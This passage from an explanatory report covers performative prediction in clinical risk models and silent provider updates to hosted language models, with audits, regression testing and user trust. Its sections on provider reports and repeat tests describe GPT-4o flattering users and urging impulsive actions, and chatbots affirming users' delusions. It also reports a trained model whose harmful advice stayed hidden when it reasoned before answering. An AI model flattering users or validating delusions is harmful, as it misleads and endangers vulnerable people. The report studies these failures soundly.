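Both rounds cover one small organisation that set its own standards and did its own grading, so another employer could rank the models differently. Models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on tasks that required judgement. Epoch dropped one task, making basic charts, from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Hong and colleagues report that Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

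## How can using a system undo its own validation?

Many AI predictions lead people to act in ways that can change the predicted outcome. Some US school districts, for example, use a model to estimate each student's chance of graduating and give extra help to students with a low chance. If the help works, some students predicted to drop out will graduate, and the model will look less accurate than it did in testing. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces machine-learning research on these "performative" effects to a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues.

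A performative effect comes from a system's own use, unlike late laboratory results or new kinds of patients, which come from outside. It can therefore begin on the first day of use and may grow as people trust the system more.

### Successful treatment looks like a false alarm

Suppose a hospital runs a model on 1,000 patients. The model flags 100 of them, whose risk of a bad event is 40% without extra treatment. The other 900 have a risk of 5%. At first nobody acts on the alerts. Then doctors start giving every flagged patient the extra treatment, which prevents half of the events in that group. Later they stop giving it.

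| Per 1,000 patients | Nobody acts on alerts | Doctors treat all flagged patients | Doctors stop acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events among the 100 flagged | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Events among the 900 not flagged | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| All events | 85 | 65 | 85 |
| Share of alerts that look right | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Apparent sensitivity | 47% | 31% | 47% |

The model estimates the risk patients would face without extra treatment, and is equally accurate in all three columns. But each patient the treatment saved now counts as a false alarm. Anyone who compared the second column with the validation result would therefore think the model had become much worse, even though 20 fewer patients came to harm.

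Doctors may draw the same conclusion. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) warn in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* that when a model appears to overestimate risk, clinicians can lose trust in it and be discouraged from using it, even though it helps. If they stop acting on its predictions, more of the predicted events occur and the model looks accurate again. They base this warning on a hypothetical model for septic shock, so it is not yet known how often hospitals go through this cycle.

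The apparent loss also depends on how many alerts doctors act on. If they treated a random half of the flagged patients, 30 events would remain and 30% of alerts would look right. Two hospitals could therefore report different results for the same model and similar patients. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) notes that patient outcomes can also differ under the same model and threshold, because clinicians may modify a recommendation and a planned treatment may never take place.

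Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this distortion on a published hospital model with an AUROC of 0.86. They changed the recorded outcomes as if doctors had treated some flagged patients who had originally gone untreated, and treatment had prevented some of the events. As the probability of treatment and the probability that it worked both approached 1, the AUROC fell to 0.24. This is far worse than guessing, because most of the events left in the data were in patients with low scores. Few real treatments work so well, but the distortion can also be large in milder cases. In a second simulation, with a million patients, a rise of 16 percentage points in the treatment rate made the share of correct alerts look about 65% lower than it was, and sensitivity about 40% lower.

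The share of unflagged patients who stay well is 95% in every column of the table. Ansari and colleagues show that this measure remains meaningful as long as the model influences doctors only through its alerts.

### Harm can make a model look accurate

The opposite error is more dangerous, because good performance figures give nobody a reason to investigate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. It reserves the therapy for those likely to live longest, using a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But these tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital has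 withdrawn the treatment from the patients who benefited most.

In a hypothetical group of 200 patients, 100 have fast-growing tumours and 100 have slow-growing ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 40 patients with fast-growing tumours and 60 with slow-growing ones survive six months, and the model's AUROC is 0.60. Under the new policy, only 20 patients with fast-growing tumours survive six months, while survival in the other group is unchanged. Twenty more patients have died, but the AUROC rises to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates now differ more.

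A change in AUROC can therefore be good or bad news, depending on who received treatment before and who receives it now. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work this out for a simple setting in which one yes-or-no feature divides the patients, and the hospital previously treated either everybody or nobody.

| Who gets treatment under the model | Who got it before | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
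|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a poor outlook | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a poor outlook | Everybody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good outlook | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good outlook | Everybody | Harm | Benefit |

The flagged patients in the first example belong in the top row, and the radiotherapy patients belong in the bottom row. In numerical experiments with treatments that help on average, harmful policies sometimes raised the AUROC by more than 0.1. Real hospitals rarely treat everybody or nobody, so the table is a guide to what might be happening and can't replace data on patients' outcomes.

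Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, in the same setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has not improved any treatment decision. Treatment either stayed the same or changed only for patients on whom it has no effect. In the first example, the flagged patients' event rate could have stayed at the predicted 40% only if treating them had no effect. This result applies to models that guide treatment. When surgeons use a score only to tell patients their risk, they do want its calibration to hold.

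Van Amsterdam and colleagues think some published reports of poor model performance should be re-examined for this reason. They cite a well-known external validation of Epic's sepsis model, where the low AUROC may partly reflect outcomes that doctors prevented.

Self-fulfilling predictions also occur outside medicine. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a bank that charges a higher interest rate to applicants with a high predicted risk of default. The higher payments make default more likely, and the bank's records then seem to confirm the prediction.

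### Retraining on altered outcomes

The usual response to a drop in performance is to retrain the model on recent data. If people have acted on the old model's predictions, the recent data include the effects of those actions. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, express the problem as a difference between two quantities. The first model, $\rho_0$, estimates the chance of the outcome Y for a patient with characteristics X. A second model, trained after the first has gone into use, estimates

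$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X, \text{do}(\rho_0(X))],$$

which is the chance of the outcome when staff have seen the first model's score and could act on it. The hospital then switches off the first model and installs the second, whose estimates are correct only if the first is still there.

In one of their examples, a model that predicts emergency hospital admissions has learned that a certain drug raises the risk. Doctors take their high-risk patients off the drug, and fewer of those patients are admitted. A new model that relates these admissions to the patients' original prescriptions would underestimate how dangerous the drug is.

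The same thing can happen to the 100 flagged patients. Suppose doctors treat anyone with a predicted risk above 30%. With treatment, these patients' observed risk is 20%, so a model retrained on that data puts them below the threshold. Doctors then stop treating them, and 40 of them have the event. The next retraining restores the 40% estimate, and treatment resumes. Under every second version of the model, 20 preventable events occur, even though each version fits its training data perfectly.

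When a model's predictions are self-fulfilling, retraining makes its errors permanent. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model gives patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance. They don't get ECMO and they die, so the retrained model puts their chance at 0%. If ECMO later improves enough to save such patients, the hospital's data will never show it.

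Liley and colleagues also prove that a better training method can appear to do worse. Its predictions may be more accurate when nobody intervenes but less accurate once people act on them. A hospital that compared the old and new versions in live use might therefore reject the better one.

### When repeated retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues asked whether a model that somebody keeps retraining will eventually stop changing. Let θ stand for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The distribution map D(θ) gives the distribution of cases that arises when the model with parameters θ is in use. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly that model does on a case z. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the cases that its own use produces:

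$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

Ordinary validation measures the average loss on a fixed set of cases from before deployment, so it can't capture the effect of θ on the data. In repeated retraining, developers put a model into use, collect the cases that follow, find the parameters that fit them best, and start again:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_t)}[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

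For sufficiently smooth problems, this process settles down if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Here ε is how far the data can move when the parameters change by one unit, so it measures how strongly the world reacts to the model. β is how strongly a change in the data can alter the slope of the loss, and γ is how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum. A larger β lets new data shift the parameters further, and a larger γ reduces that shift. Each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the resting point by at most εβ/γ, which the condition keeps below 1.

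For example, an app might predict how long a shortcut will take. The longer the predicted time, the fewer drivers choose the road and the faster traffic moves. Suppose the actual time is 60 minutes minus half the predicted time. The app first predicts 20 minutes, and the drive takes 50. After retraining it predicts 50, and the drive takes 35. The next predictions are 35, 42.5 and 38.75, and they settle at 40, where the predicted and actual times match. With a squared-error loss, γ and β are equal and ε is 0.5, so the condition holds. If drivers react twice as strongly, the actual time is 60 minutes minus the whole predicted time, and ε is 1. The predictions then alternate between 20 and 40 forever, and each is wrong by 20 minutes. Liley and colleagues prove a similar result for medical risk scores, which can swing between two values if doctors respond strongly enough.

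Training on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one can help. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that such methods converge on a stable model for a broader class of problems than training on the latest round alone. If the app that alternates between 20 and 40 minutes were trained on both rounds together, it would predict 30 minutes, and the drive would take 30.

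Liley and colleagues note that people tend to trust a model more if it appears stable. But a stable model can still lead to bad decisions. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. If doctors treat in proportion to the predicted risk, the score might settle at 30%, because that score prompts moderate treatment, which brings the actual risk to 30%. The score is then accurate, but the patient gets less treatment than their untreated risk of 50% would call for.

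A stable model can even have the highest performative risk of any model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that retraining can settle on such a model when ε lies between γ/2β and γ/β. One example is the loss γθ²/2 − βθz, where the average z is εθ. If γ and β are 1 and ε is 0.8, each retraining multiplies θ by 0.8, so θ shrinks towards 0. The performative risk is −0.3θ², which is highest at 0. Retraining moves θ towards 0 because it treats the latest data as fixed, even though a θ further from 0 would produce data on which the model does better.

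### Withholding predictions from a random group

One remedy is for the hospital to choose a random group of patients, calculate no scores for them, and treat them as it would if the model didn't exist. Their outcomes show what happens without the model, so developers can use them to check the old version or train a new one. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues stress that patients who received a score but no treatment can't substitute for this group, because doctors had reasons not to treat them.

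Withholding scores harms some patients in the group. Suppose the hospital in the first example wants to estimate the flagged patients' true event rate to within about 10 percentage points. It needs roughly 92 flagged patients who go without treatment, and since the model flags one patient in ten, it must withhold the scores of about 920 patients. About 18 of these patients would have an event that treatment would have prevented.

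Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that this looks ethically doubtful but argue that refusing to do it is often worse, because everyone's scores grow less accurate without such a group. Having one limits the number of people who go without a good score. Under their assumptions, the total harm can be kept from growing faster than $N^{2/3}$ for a population of N. With eight times as many patients, the harm would rise at most about fourfold, so large health systems have the strongest case for doing it. If a strategy leaves a lasting error in the scores, the total harm grows in proportion to N.

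Ansari and colleagues' main example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. Women whose scores were withheld would still receive the usual care, but doctors would allocate aspirin less accurately and more of the women would become ill. Ansari and colleagues think this problem grows once clinicians have built a model into their routine, because its absence may then put patients at risk.

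A hospital network can also randomly assign whole wards or teams to work with or without the model, then compare their patients' outcomes. This tests whether using the model helps, which is more useful to know than whether its predictions come true. But Balcarcel and colleagues point out that such trials are costly and can take years, by which time the model may need an update and another test.

### Correcting the figures for treatment

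Ansari and colleagues propose a way to estimate what the results would have been without the model, so that no patient has to go without it. Their formula for the true share of correct alerts is

$$P(D_{M=0} \mid A) = P(D \mid A) - \frac{CE(M)}{P(A)}.$$

The left side of the formula is the chance that a flagged patient would have the event if the model were not in use. P(D|A) is the share of flagged patients who have the event now, and P(A) is the share of all patients flagged. CE(M) is the change the model has caused in the overall event rate. In the first example, events fell from 85 to 65 per 1,000, so CE(M) is −0.02. The formula gives 0.20 + 0.02/0.10, which is the original 40%. A similar formula recovers the original sensitivity of 47%.

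Finding CE(M) is the hard part. Comparing event rates before and after deployment can mislead, because patients and treatments may also have changed. Ansari and colleagues instead multiply the effect of treatment on those who receive it by the share of patients treated, then subtract the same product for the period before deployment. In the example, treatment lowers risk by 20 percentage points and the share of patients treated rises from zero to 10%, which again gives −0.02.

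The correction is therefore only as accurate as the estimate of the treatment's effect. If analysts wrongly believed that treatment lowered risk by 25 points, they would put the share of correct alerts at 45%. Such errors are likely when doctors treat patients for reasons missing from the records, because treated and untreated patients then differ in ways that analysts can't adjust for. Simply adding treatment to the model as another input doesn't help, because doctors tend to treat the sickest patients and the model may learn to associate treatment with higher risk.

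In Ansari and colleagues' simulations, the corrected figures closely tracked the true ones. But the simulations left out the main difficulty, because the simulated clinicians gave no weight to information that only they could see. The method also requires a yes-or-no outcome and a single prediction per patient, so it would not suit Epic's sepsis model, which scores each patient repeatedly. More generally, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024) show in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* that, without a randomised experiment or further assumptions, analysts can recover the original risk only if they have measured additional variables that account for the whole difference between the periods with and without the model.

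### Trust can delay the discovery of a real decline

Another way to avoid altered outcomes is to monitor only patients who received no extra treatment. How well this works depends on how much clinicians trust the model. If they treat half of the 100 flagged patients, 50 remain for monitoring. If they treat 95, only five remain, and a change in the high-risk group takes far longer to detect.

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, simulated three levels of clinician trust in an algorithm's predictions. Clinicians with no trust made treatment decisions unrelated to the predictions. Those with moderate trust treated patients at a rate equal to their predicted risk, so 30% of patients with a 30% predicted risk received treatment. Those with too much trust treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and hardly anyone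 below it. The researchers then changed the patients' true risks and recorded how long a statistical monitor took to raise an alarm.

When the change mainly affected the highest-risk patients, more trust in the model substantially delayed detection, because the monitor had data on few of the patients whose risk had changed. When the change was largest at both ends of the risk scale, trust made little difference and may have shortened the delay, because the change showed up in the untreated low-risk patients. A hospital whose clinicians closely follow a model may therefore be slow to notice when it fails for the sickest patients. Feng and colleagues suggest teaching clinicians not to over-rely on the model or, where ethical, withholding its recommendations for some patients at random.

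Retraining delayed the alarms too. After a large change in risk, the median alarm came 80 observations later if the model was learning continuously. After a small change, the monitor raised an alarm less than half the time, often because retraining had already corrected the model. Feng and colleagues also tested the monitor on real surgical records, using a model that predicts nausea after an operation. The monitor raised an alarm about the fixed version during the Covid-19 pandemic, while a continually retrained version stayed well calibrated. Retraining can work well if the outcomes it learns from are sound.

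### Applicants, attackers and experienced users

Doctors who act on a prediction change the outcome, whereas the people it is about may change the input, which researchers call strategic classification. In an example from Kehrenberg and colleagues, a model predicts students' success partly from the number of books in their homes. A family that learns this may buy books to improve a child's chance of admission. Owning many books was a sign in the training data that a family valued learning, but it is a weaker sign once families buy books to influence the prediction.

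The damage depends on whether people improve only the input the model uses or also the outcome it predicts. Suppose 1,000 loan applicants have a clean six-month payment record and 5% of them default. Another 200 people, with a default risk of 20%, learn that the lender checks those six months and pay every bill on time until they have applied. If they then return to their old habits, the group with clean records has 90 defaults among 1,200 people, or 7.5%, and the lender's model underestimates the risk. This is concept drift, because the same clean record now corresponds to a higher risk of default. If the 200 people had changed their habits permanently and now defaulted at 5%, the model would still be accurate.

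Attackers have a strong motive to adapt to a model. Kehrenberg and colleagues count adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input as little as possible to get a different result, as a form of performative prediction, where using a model changes the data it has to predict. A bank may validate a fraud filter on last year's fraud, but criminals whose payments the filter blocks will try other methods and keep using those that get through. New fraud then clusters where the filter is weakest, so the filter's average score on old cases is a poor guide to how well it will perform on new ones. The basic theory of performative prediction doesn't describe this well because it assumes that people react to each model as if it were the first, though some extensions let the reaction depend on what came before.

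Users of language models adapt as they learn what a model can do. In the Oxford-led trial, people often left important symptoms out of their first message. Someone who does this may describe their symptoms more fully next time, which would bring performance closer to the test result.

Good experiences with a system can encourage users to make harder requests, which lowers the accuracy they see. Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of routine requests and 60% of difficult ones. A new user who makes one difficult request in ten gets a correct answer 87% of the time. If this success encourages the user to make difficult requests half of the time, the figure falls to 75%, although the model is the same. A user who still expected 87% would have a trust gap of 12 percentage points.

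## What happens when the provider changes the model?

Most people and companies that use a large language model reach it through an app such as ChatGPT or through an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send it requests. The model itself runs on its provider's computers. Users pick a model by name, but the provider decides what runs under that name, so performance can change even if the users, their questions and the correct answers stay the same.

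A hosted model's answer depends on several parts that the provider controls. The weights, the numbers set in training, determine how likely each next word is. A system prompt, which the provider adds before the user's text, gives instructions about things like tone and length. Safety filters may block a request or an answer. The serving software controls which computers handle a request, how precisely they calculate, and how they pick each word from the probabilities. Many models also have a default setting for how long they reason before answering. A provider can change any of these without changing the model's name.

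### Changed delivery and replacement

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) separates two kinds of change. In version drift, the model stays the same but the provider delivers it differently. For example, Anthropic redeployed its model Fable 5 on 1 July 2026 with the same weights and a new safety filter. In product drift, the provider replaces or removes the model behind a name. For example, Google has sent requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash since 8 October 2026. Both companies documented these changes. Developers call an unannounced change of either kind a silent update.

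Some model names, such as those ending in "latest", are meant to point to whatever version the provider currently prefers. A pinned name, which often contains a date, is supposed to keep pointing to one version. Pinning gives only partial protection, however. Facchini read the public documents of five model providers and one hosting company and found no contract that guaranteed a stable model. Anthropic made the firmest promise of a fixed model, but that promise did not cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. OpenAI states in its documentation that its infrastructure changes a few times a year and that this can alter the output of an unchanged model.

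In the documents, providers promised between zero and six months' notice before retiring a generally available model. Facchini could compare promised and actual notice in two cases, one at OpenAI and one at Mistral. In each case, the company had promised six months and gave three.

### Why an audit can expire

New York City requires employers to commission an independent bias audit of AI tools they use in hiring, and they can rely on the result for up to a year. Facchini tested whether an audit would stay accurate for that long. In September 2025, models from four providers read the same startup pitch alongside founder profiles that varied in name and university, then decided whether to invest and how much. Each model made 5,400 such decisions.

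A year later, only one of the four models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name and through the same route. Facchini gave it identical prompts, and it still offered more money to founders from elite universities, but the gap had shrunk from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. It no longer preferred founders with French names over those with White American names, a gap that had been 0.30 standard deviations in 2025. In another repeat five weeks later, the university gap was 0.38, so this measure seems to vary little between runs.

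The evidence for a change is good but not overwhelming. Taken together, the nine effects Facchini measured differed significantly between the two years. No single effect differed significantly under the strictest test, which treats the 36 founder names as the sample rather than the thousands of decisions. Facchini also can't tell whether OpenAI changed the model itself or how it delivers GPT-4.1. This hardly matters to someone relying on the 2025 audit, because its numbers are out of date either way.

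The newer models from all four providers also favoured founders from elite universities, though not always in the same way. DeepSeek's older model funded these founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and its successor 33 points more often. Among founders who got money, the gap in the amount they received fell from about €30,000 to €9,000. An auditor who looked only at the amounts would have concluded that the preference had become weaker. Because the preference persisted but its size and form changed, Facchini recommends auditing whole classes of models instead of single ones.

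### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known early study of such changes, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Many readers took the results as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

One test asked GPT-4 to solve 50 easy programming problems and reply with code only. In March, 52% of its replies ran and passed the problem's tests, but in June only 10% did. The June version had begun to wrap its code in formatting marks, which display code neatly in a chat window but cause errors in a programming environment. When Chen and colleagues removed everything except the code, the March figure stayed at 52% and the June figure rose to 70%. GPT-4 had become better at writing correct programs but worse at following the format instruction.

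*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique published soon afterwards, bases its main objection on this distinction between capability and behaviour. It also challenges a test in which GPT-4 had to say whether numbers were prime. The first version of the study used only prime numbers. The critique reports that the March version of GPT-4 called almost every number prime and the June version almost none, so without composite numbers in the test, a change in what the model guessed looked like a loss of skill.

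Chen and colleagues then tested 500 primes and 500 composite numbers and found that accuracy still fell, from 84% in March to 51% in June. They drew their composites at random, and most random composites have a small factor that is easy to spot, whereas the critique used composites with no factor below 30. The March version may therefore have been good at easy composites and poor at hard ones. The size of the drop also depended on the prompt. When the prompt did not ask for step-by-step reasoning, accuracy was 60% in March and 51% in June. When it did, the March version wrote out its steps and gained 24 points, while the June version gave only an answer and gained almost nothing.

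The critique concedes that lost capability and changed behaviour can harm users equally. A company whose software ran GPT-4's replies directly would have gone from 52 working programs in 100 to 10. But the two problems need different remedies. Stripping out the formatting marks would have given this company 70 working programs, but it would not have helped if the model had lost the ability to program.

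### What repeat tests found in 2026

Open models, whose weights anyone can download, allow a cleaner comparison because old versions remain available. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three successive generations of four open families: Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. Each model answered the same 200 questions from each of five benchmarks on truthfulness, fairness and safety, with three wordings of the prompt. Scores changed by an average of 8.0 percentage points from one generation to the next. The researchers estimated that chance alone would have produced a change of about 2.2 points if the models in a family had been equally good.

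Nearly half of the changes, 47.5%, were for the worse. On a test of common misconceptions, Qwen's score rose from 42.5% to 51.3% and then fell to 24.7%. These were openly announced releases, some of them larger than their predecessors, so the study doesn't show how silent updates affect performance. The models were also small, and four of the five benchmarks were modified versions. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that one generation's score applies to the next generation in the same model family.

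ChatGPT-5's behaviour on one test changed while its name stayed the same. In the test, another language model plays a person with delusions or conspiracy beliefs and talks to a chatbot for 20 turns. A grader model then counts harmful behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help. When the test's creator ran it on the API model gpt-5-chat-latest in August 2025, harmful behaviour was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test in October with the same 14 opening messages, and the ratio had roughly reversed.

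Differences in how the two teams ran the test are unlikely to explain the change, because GPT-4o's results barely moved between August and October. Kirgis and colleagues overstate the problem when they conclude that safety benchmarking is "practically for naught" if a model can change so much under one name. GPT-4o's results were stable in the same comparison, and the name gpt-5-chat-latest doesn't imply a fixed version.

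The same study found that API test results may not reflect how the app behaves, even on the same day. OpenAI offers certain API models so that developers can test how ChatGPT behaves. In the app, GPT-4o suggested outside help 40 times as often as it did through the API and showed about half as much harmful behaviour. With ChatGPT-5, the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction.

In the third case, the model name was pinned. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) used GPT-4o as a judge. A second model answered tasks using one of 11 strategies, such as reasoning step by step, and came to favour the strategies whose answers GPT-4o preferred. Liu measured how far habits learned on text tasks carried over to tasks about images, on a scale where 0 means no effect and anything above 0.5 is strong. Eight runs in May 2026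 averaged 1.18, but eight runs of the same experiment in June all gave exactly 0.

Liu attributes this to a silent update of GPT-4o, but that is an inference. Both sets of runs used an intermediary's server to request a version dated August 2024, which was supposed to stay fixed. The intermediary could have changed something or sent the requests to a different model. When Liu used another route on 27 June, the effect returned, at 0.99. A result of exactly 0 in every run could also come from a technical fault, such as the program failing to read the judge's replies and so never adjusting its strategies. Elsewhere in the study, Liu discarded a GPT-4o result of zero as a data error. Whatever the cause, the experiment shows that requesting the same dated model by the same route can produce opposite results a month apart.

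### A better model can lead to worse decisions

Even an update that improves a model can harm the people who use it. Users learn from experience where a model is reliable, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, borrow a term from software engineering, where an update is backward compatible if older programs still work with it. They define a compatibility score for an old model $h_1$ and a new model $h_2$:

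$$C(h_1,h_2)=\frac{\text{number of cases that both models get right}}{\text{number of cases that the old model gets right}}$$

The score is 1 if the new model makes no new errors, and 0 if it gets wrong everything the old one got right.

Suppose the old model is right on 80 of 100 cases. A user has learned which 80, accepts the model's advice on them, and solves the other 20 alone with 60% success. Together they get 80 + 12 = 92 cases right. The provider then installs a model that is right on 85 cases, but on only 70 of the old 80, so the compatibility score is 70/80, or 0.875. If the user's habits stay the same, they now get 70 + 12 = 82 cases right. The new model's other 15 correct answers don't help, because they are all on cases where the user doesn't take its advice.

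| Correct out of 100 | Model alone | User with old habits | User who has learned the new pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 80 | 92 | 92 |
| New model, compatibility 0.875 | 85 | 82 | 94 |
| New model, compatibility 1 | 85 | 92 | 94 |

The last column assumes that the user again knows exactly which cases the model gets right and solves 60% of the rest. Both new models then lead to the same result, so incompatibility worsens the result only until the user has adjusted.

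An experiment by Bansal and colleagues showed that an update can make an AI system more accurate but leave its users worse off. Online workers judged whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI system that was right 80% of the time. They earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice, lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice, and could get the right answer for no reward. Always accepting the advice earned nothing on average, so to make money workers had to learn which objects the system misjudged, such as blue squares. After 75 of 150 rounds, an update raised the system's accuracy to 85% for some workers. Their earnings rose when the update only removed errors, but workers whose updated system made errors on new kinds of objects earned less than workers whose system had not improved.

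Ordinary training does little to prevent new errors. Bansal and colleagues trained models on 200 examples and again on 5,000, using data on reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. The larger training set raised the AUROC every time, but compatibility scores were only 0.40 to 0.76. The lowest score came from a model of hospital deaths whose AUROC had risen from 0.68 to 0.77. Penalizing new errors during training raised compatibility, at first with little loss of performance and then with larger losses.

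Average accuracy can hide such errors in language models too. In Chen and colleagues' test on medical exam questions, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Between 4.2% and 8.2% of all answers must have gone from right to wrong, which puts the compatibility score between 0.91 and 0.95. Some of these changes may be random, since a language model can answer the same question differently when asked twice.

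An updated model can score low without making anyone's decisions worse if its new errors fall on cases where users never followed the model's advice. The score also counts all errors equally, although a missed cancer matters more than a false alarm.

### What providers have reported

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made it too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted that the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o had already received five major updates since its launch.

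In August and September 2025, three technical faults made some answers from Anthropic's Claude models worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that one fault sent requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 when it began on 5 August. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers later raised that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had repeated problems while others noticed nothing. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

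Anthropic took weeks to find the causes. Its regular tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The faults also had different symptoms on different hardware, so users' complaints seemed to contradict one another.

A similar episode followed in spring 2026 in the coding tool Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three changes in the product and says the models offered through the API were unaffected. On 4 March, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to make answers faster. It told users in the product, but most kept the new default, and many found the tool less intelligent. On 26 March, a bug began deleting Claude's earlier reasoning at every turn in sessions that had been idle for an hour, which made Claude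 forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April, a new line in the system prompt limited the length of Claude's answers and made its code worse. Anthropic had reversed all three changes by 20 April.

These accounts come from the companies themselves, and outsiders can't check most of the details. They are still useful because both Anthropic reports describe failures that the company's tests missed at first and that users' complaints helped reveal.

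Some users lost confidence in the company as well as the tool. Fortune (2026) reported that several had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Others felt that Anthropic had dismissed their complaints for weeks. Such reports do not show how common these reactions were among all users. Experiments can address the separate question of whether trust returns after a repair.

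People may also object when a provider removes a model they like. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Press reports cited by Kirgis and colleagues describe a backlash over the new model's colder responses, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon spoke of bringing GPT-4o back. Yet in conversations Kirgis and colleagues ran in the app, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour as its successor, including more flattery. An update can make a model safer and still reduce trust among people who liked how the earlier model responded.

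### Testing an update before adopting it

Software developers routinely run regression tests, which check that a new version still does what the old one did. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose the same for companies that build products on a hosted model. The company writes down what the model must do, then groups its test prompts by the kind of harm a failure would cause. It adopts an update only if every group meets its own threshold, so a gain in one group can't hide a loss in another. A coding assistant, for example, might have to pass 95% of database tests, produce correctly formatted output every time and never write insecure code.

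Chishti and colleagues tried this by hand with 25 prompts on seven Claude models. Database and login code was reliable across models, but tasks that required a strict data format often failed. One model wrote JavaScript when the prompt asked for Python. A database function passed all its tests one day and failed one the next, under the same model name. They suspect an unannounced change to the model, but chance could explain it equally well, since identical prompts also gave different results in their other runs.

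Randomness in a model's answers makes strict thresholds hard to use. If a model has a 95% chance of succeeding on each of 25 prompts, it will fail at least one of them in 72% of test rounds. A company that demanded a perfect round would usually reject a model that had not changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) recommends first testing the same model twice. The difference between the two rounds shows how much variation to expect without an update, and only a larger difference after an update counts as evidence of change. Testers who find no difference should also state how large a change they could have missed.

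Changing a model's reasoning setting can matter as well. Kaplan trained a small open model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers to test questions looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. Kaplan induced these changes deliberately, so they may not resemble a provider's updates. But a company that tests a model with long reasoning and then shortens it to save money could miss a similar problem.

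Even thorough tests cover only part of what users do. Anthropic's limit on answer length passed several weeks of internal testing, and a 3% drop in performance appeared only in a broader set of tests run after the complaints. The company now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the system prompt, and to introduce risky changes gradually.

A company can test an update in advance only if it knows the update is coming and can keep using the old version in the meantime. If it uses a pinned model, it has until that model's retirement date, which for GPT-4.1 was three months after OpenAI's announcement. If the provider updates the model silently, the company can only repeat its tests regularly and compare the results with earlier ones.

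## Do people notice when a system gets worse?

A company that builds on a language model can repeat its tests after an update, but the nurse, driver or customer who uses a system every day rarely has a test set. To notice a decline, these users depend on what the developer tells them about accuracy, on learning later whether the answers were right, and on comparing the answers with their own judgement.

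### Stated accuracy and feedback

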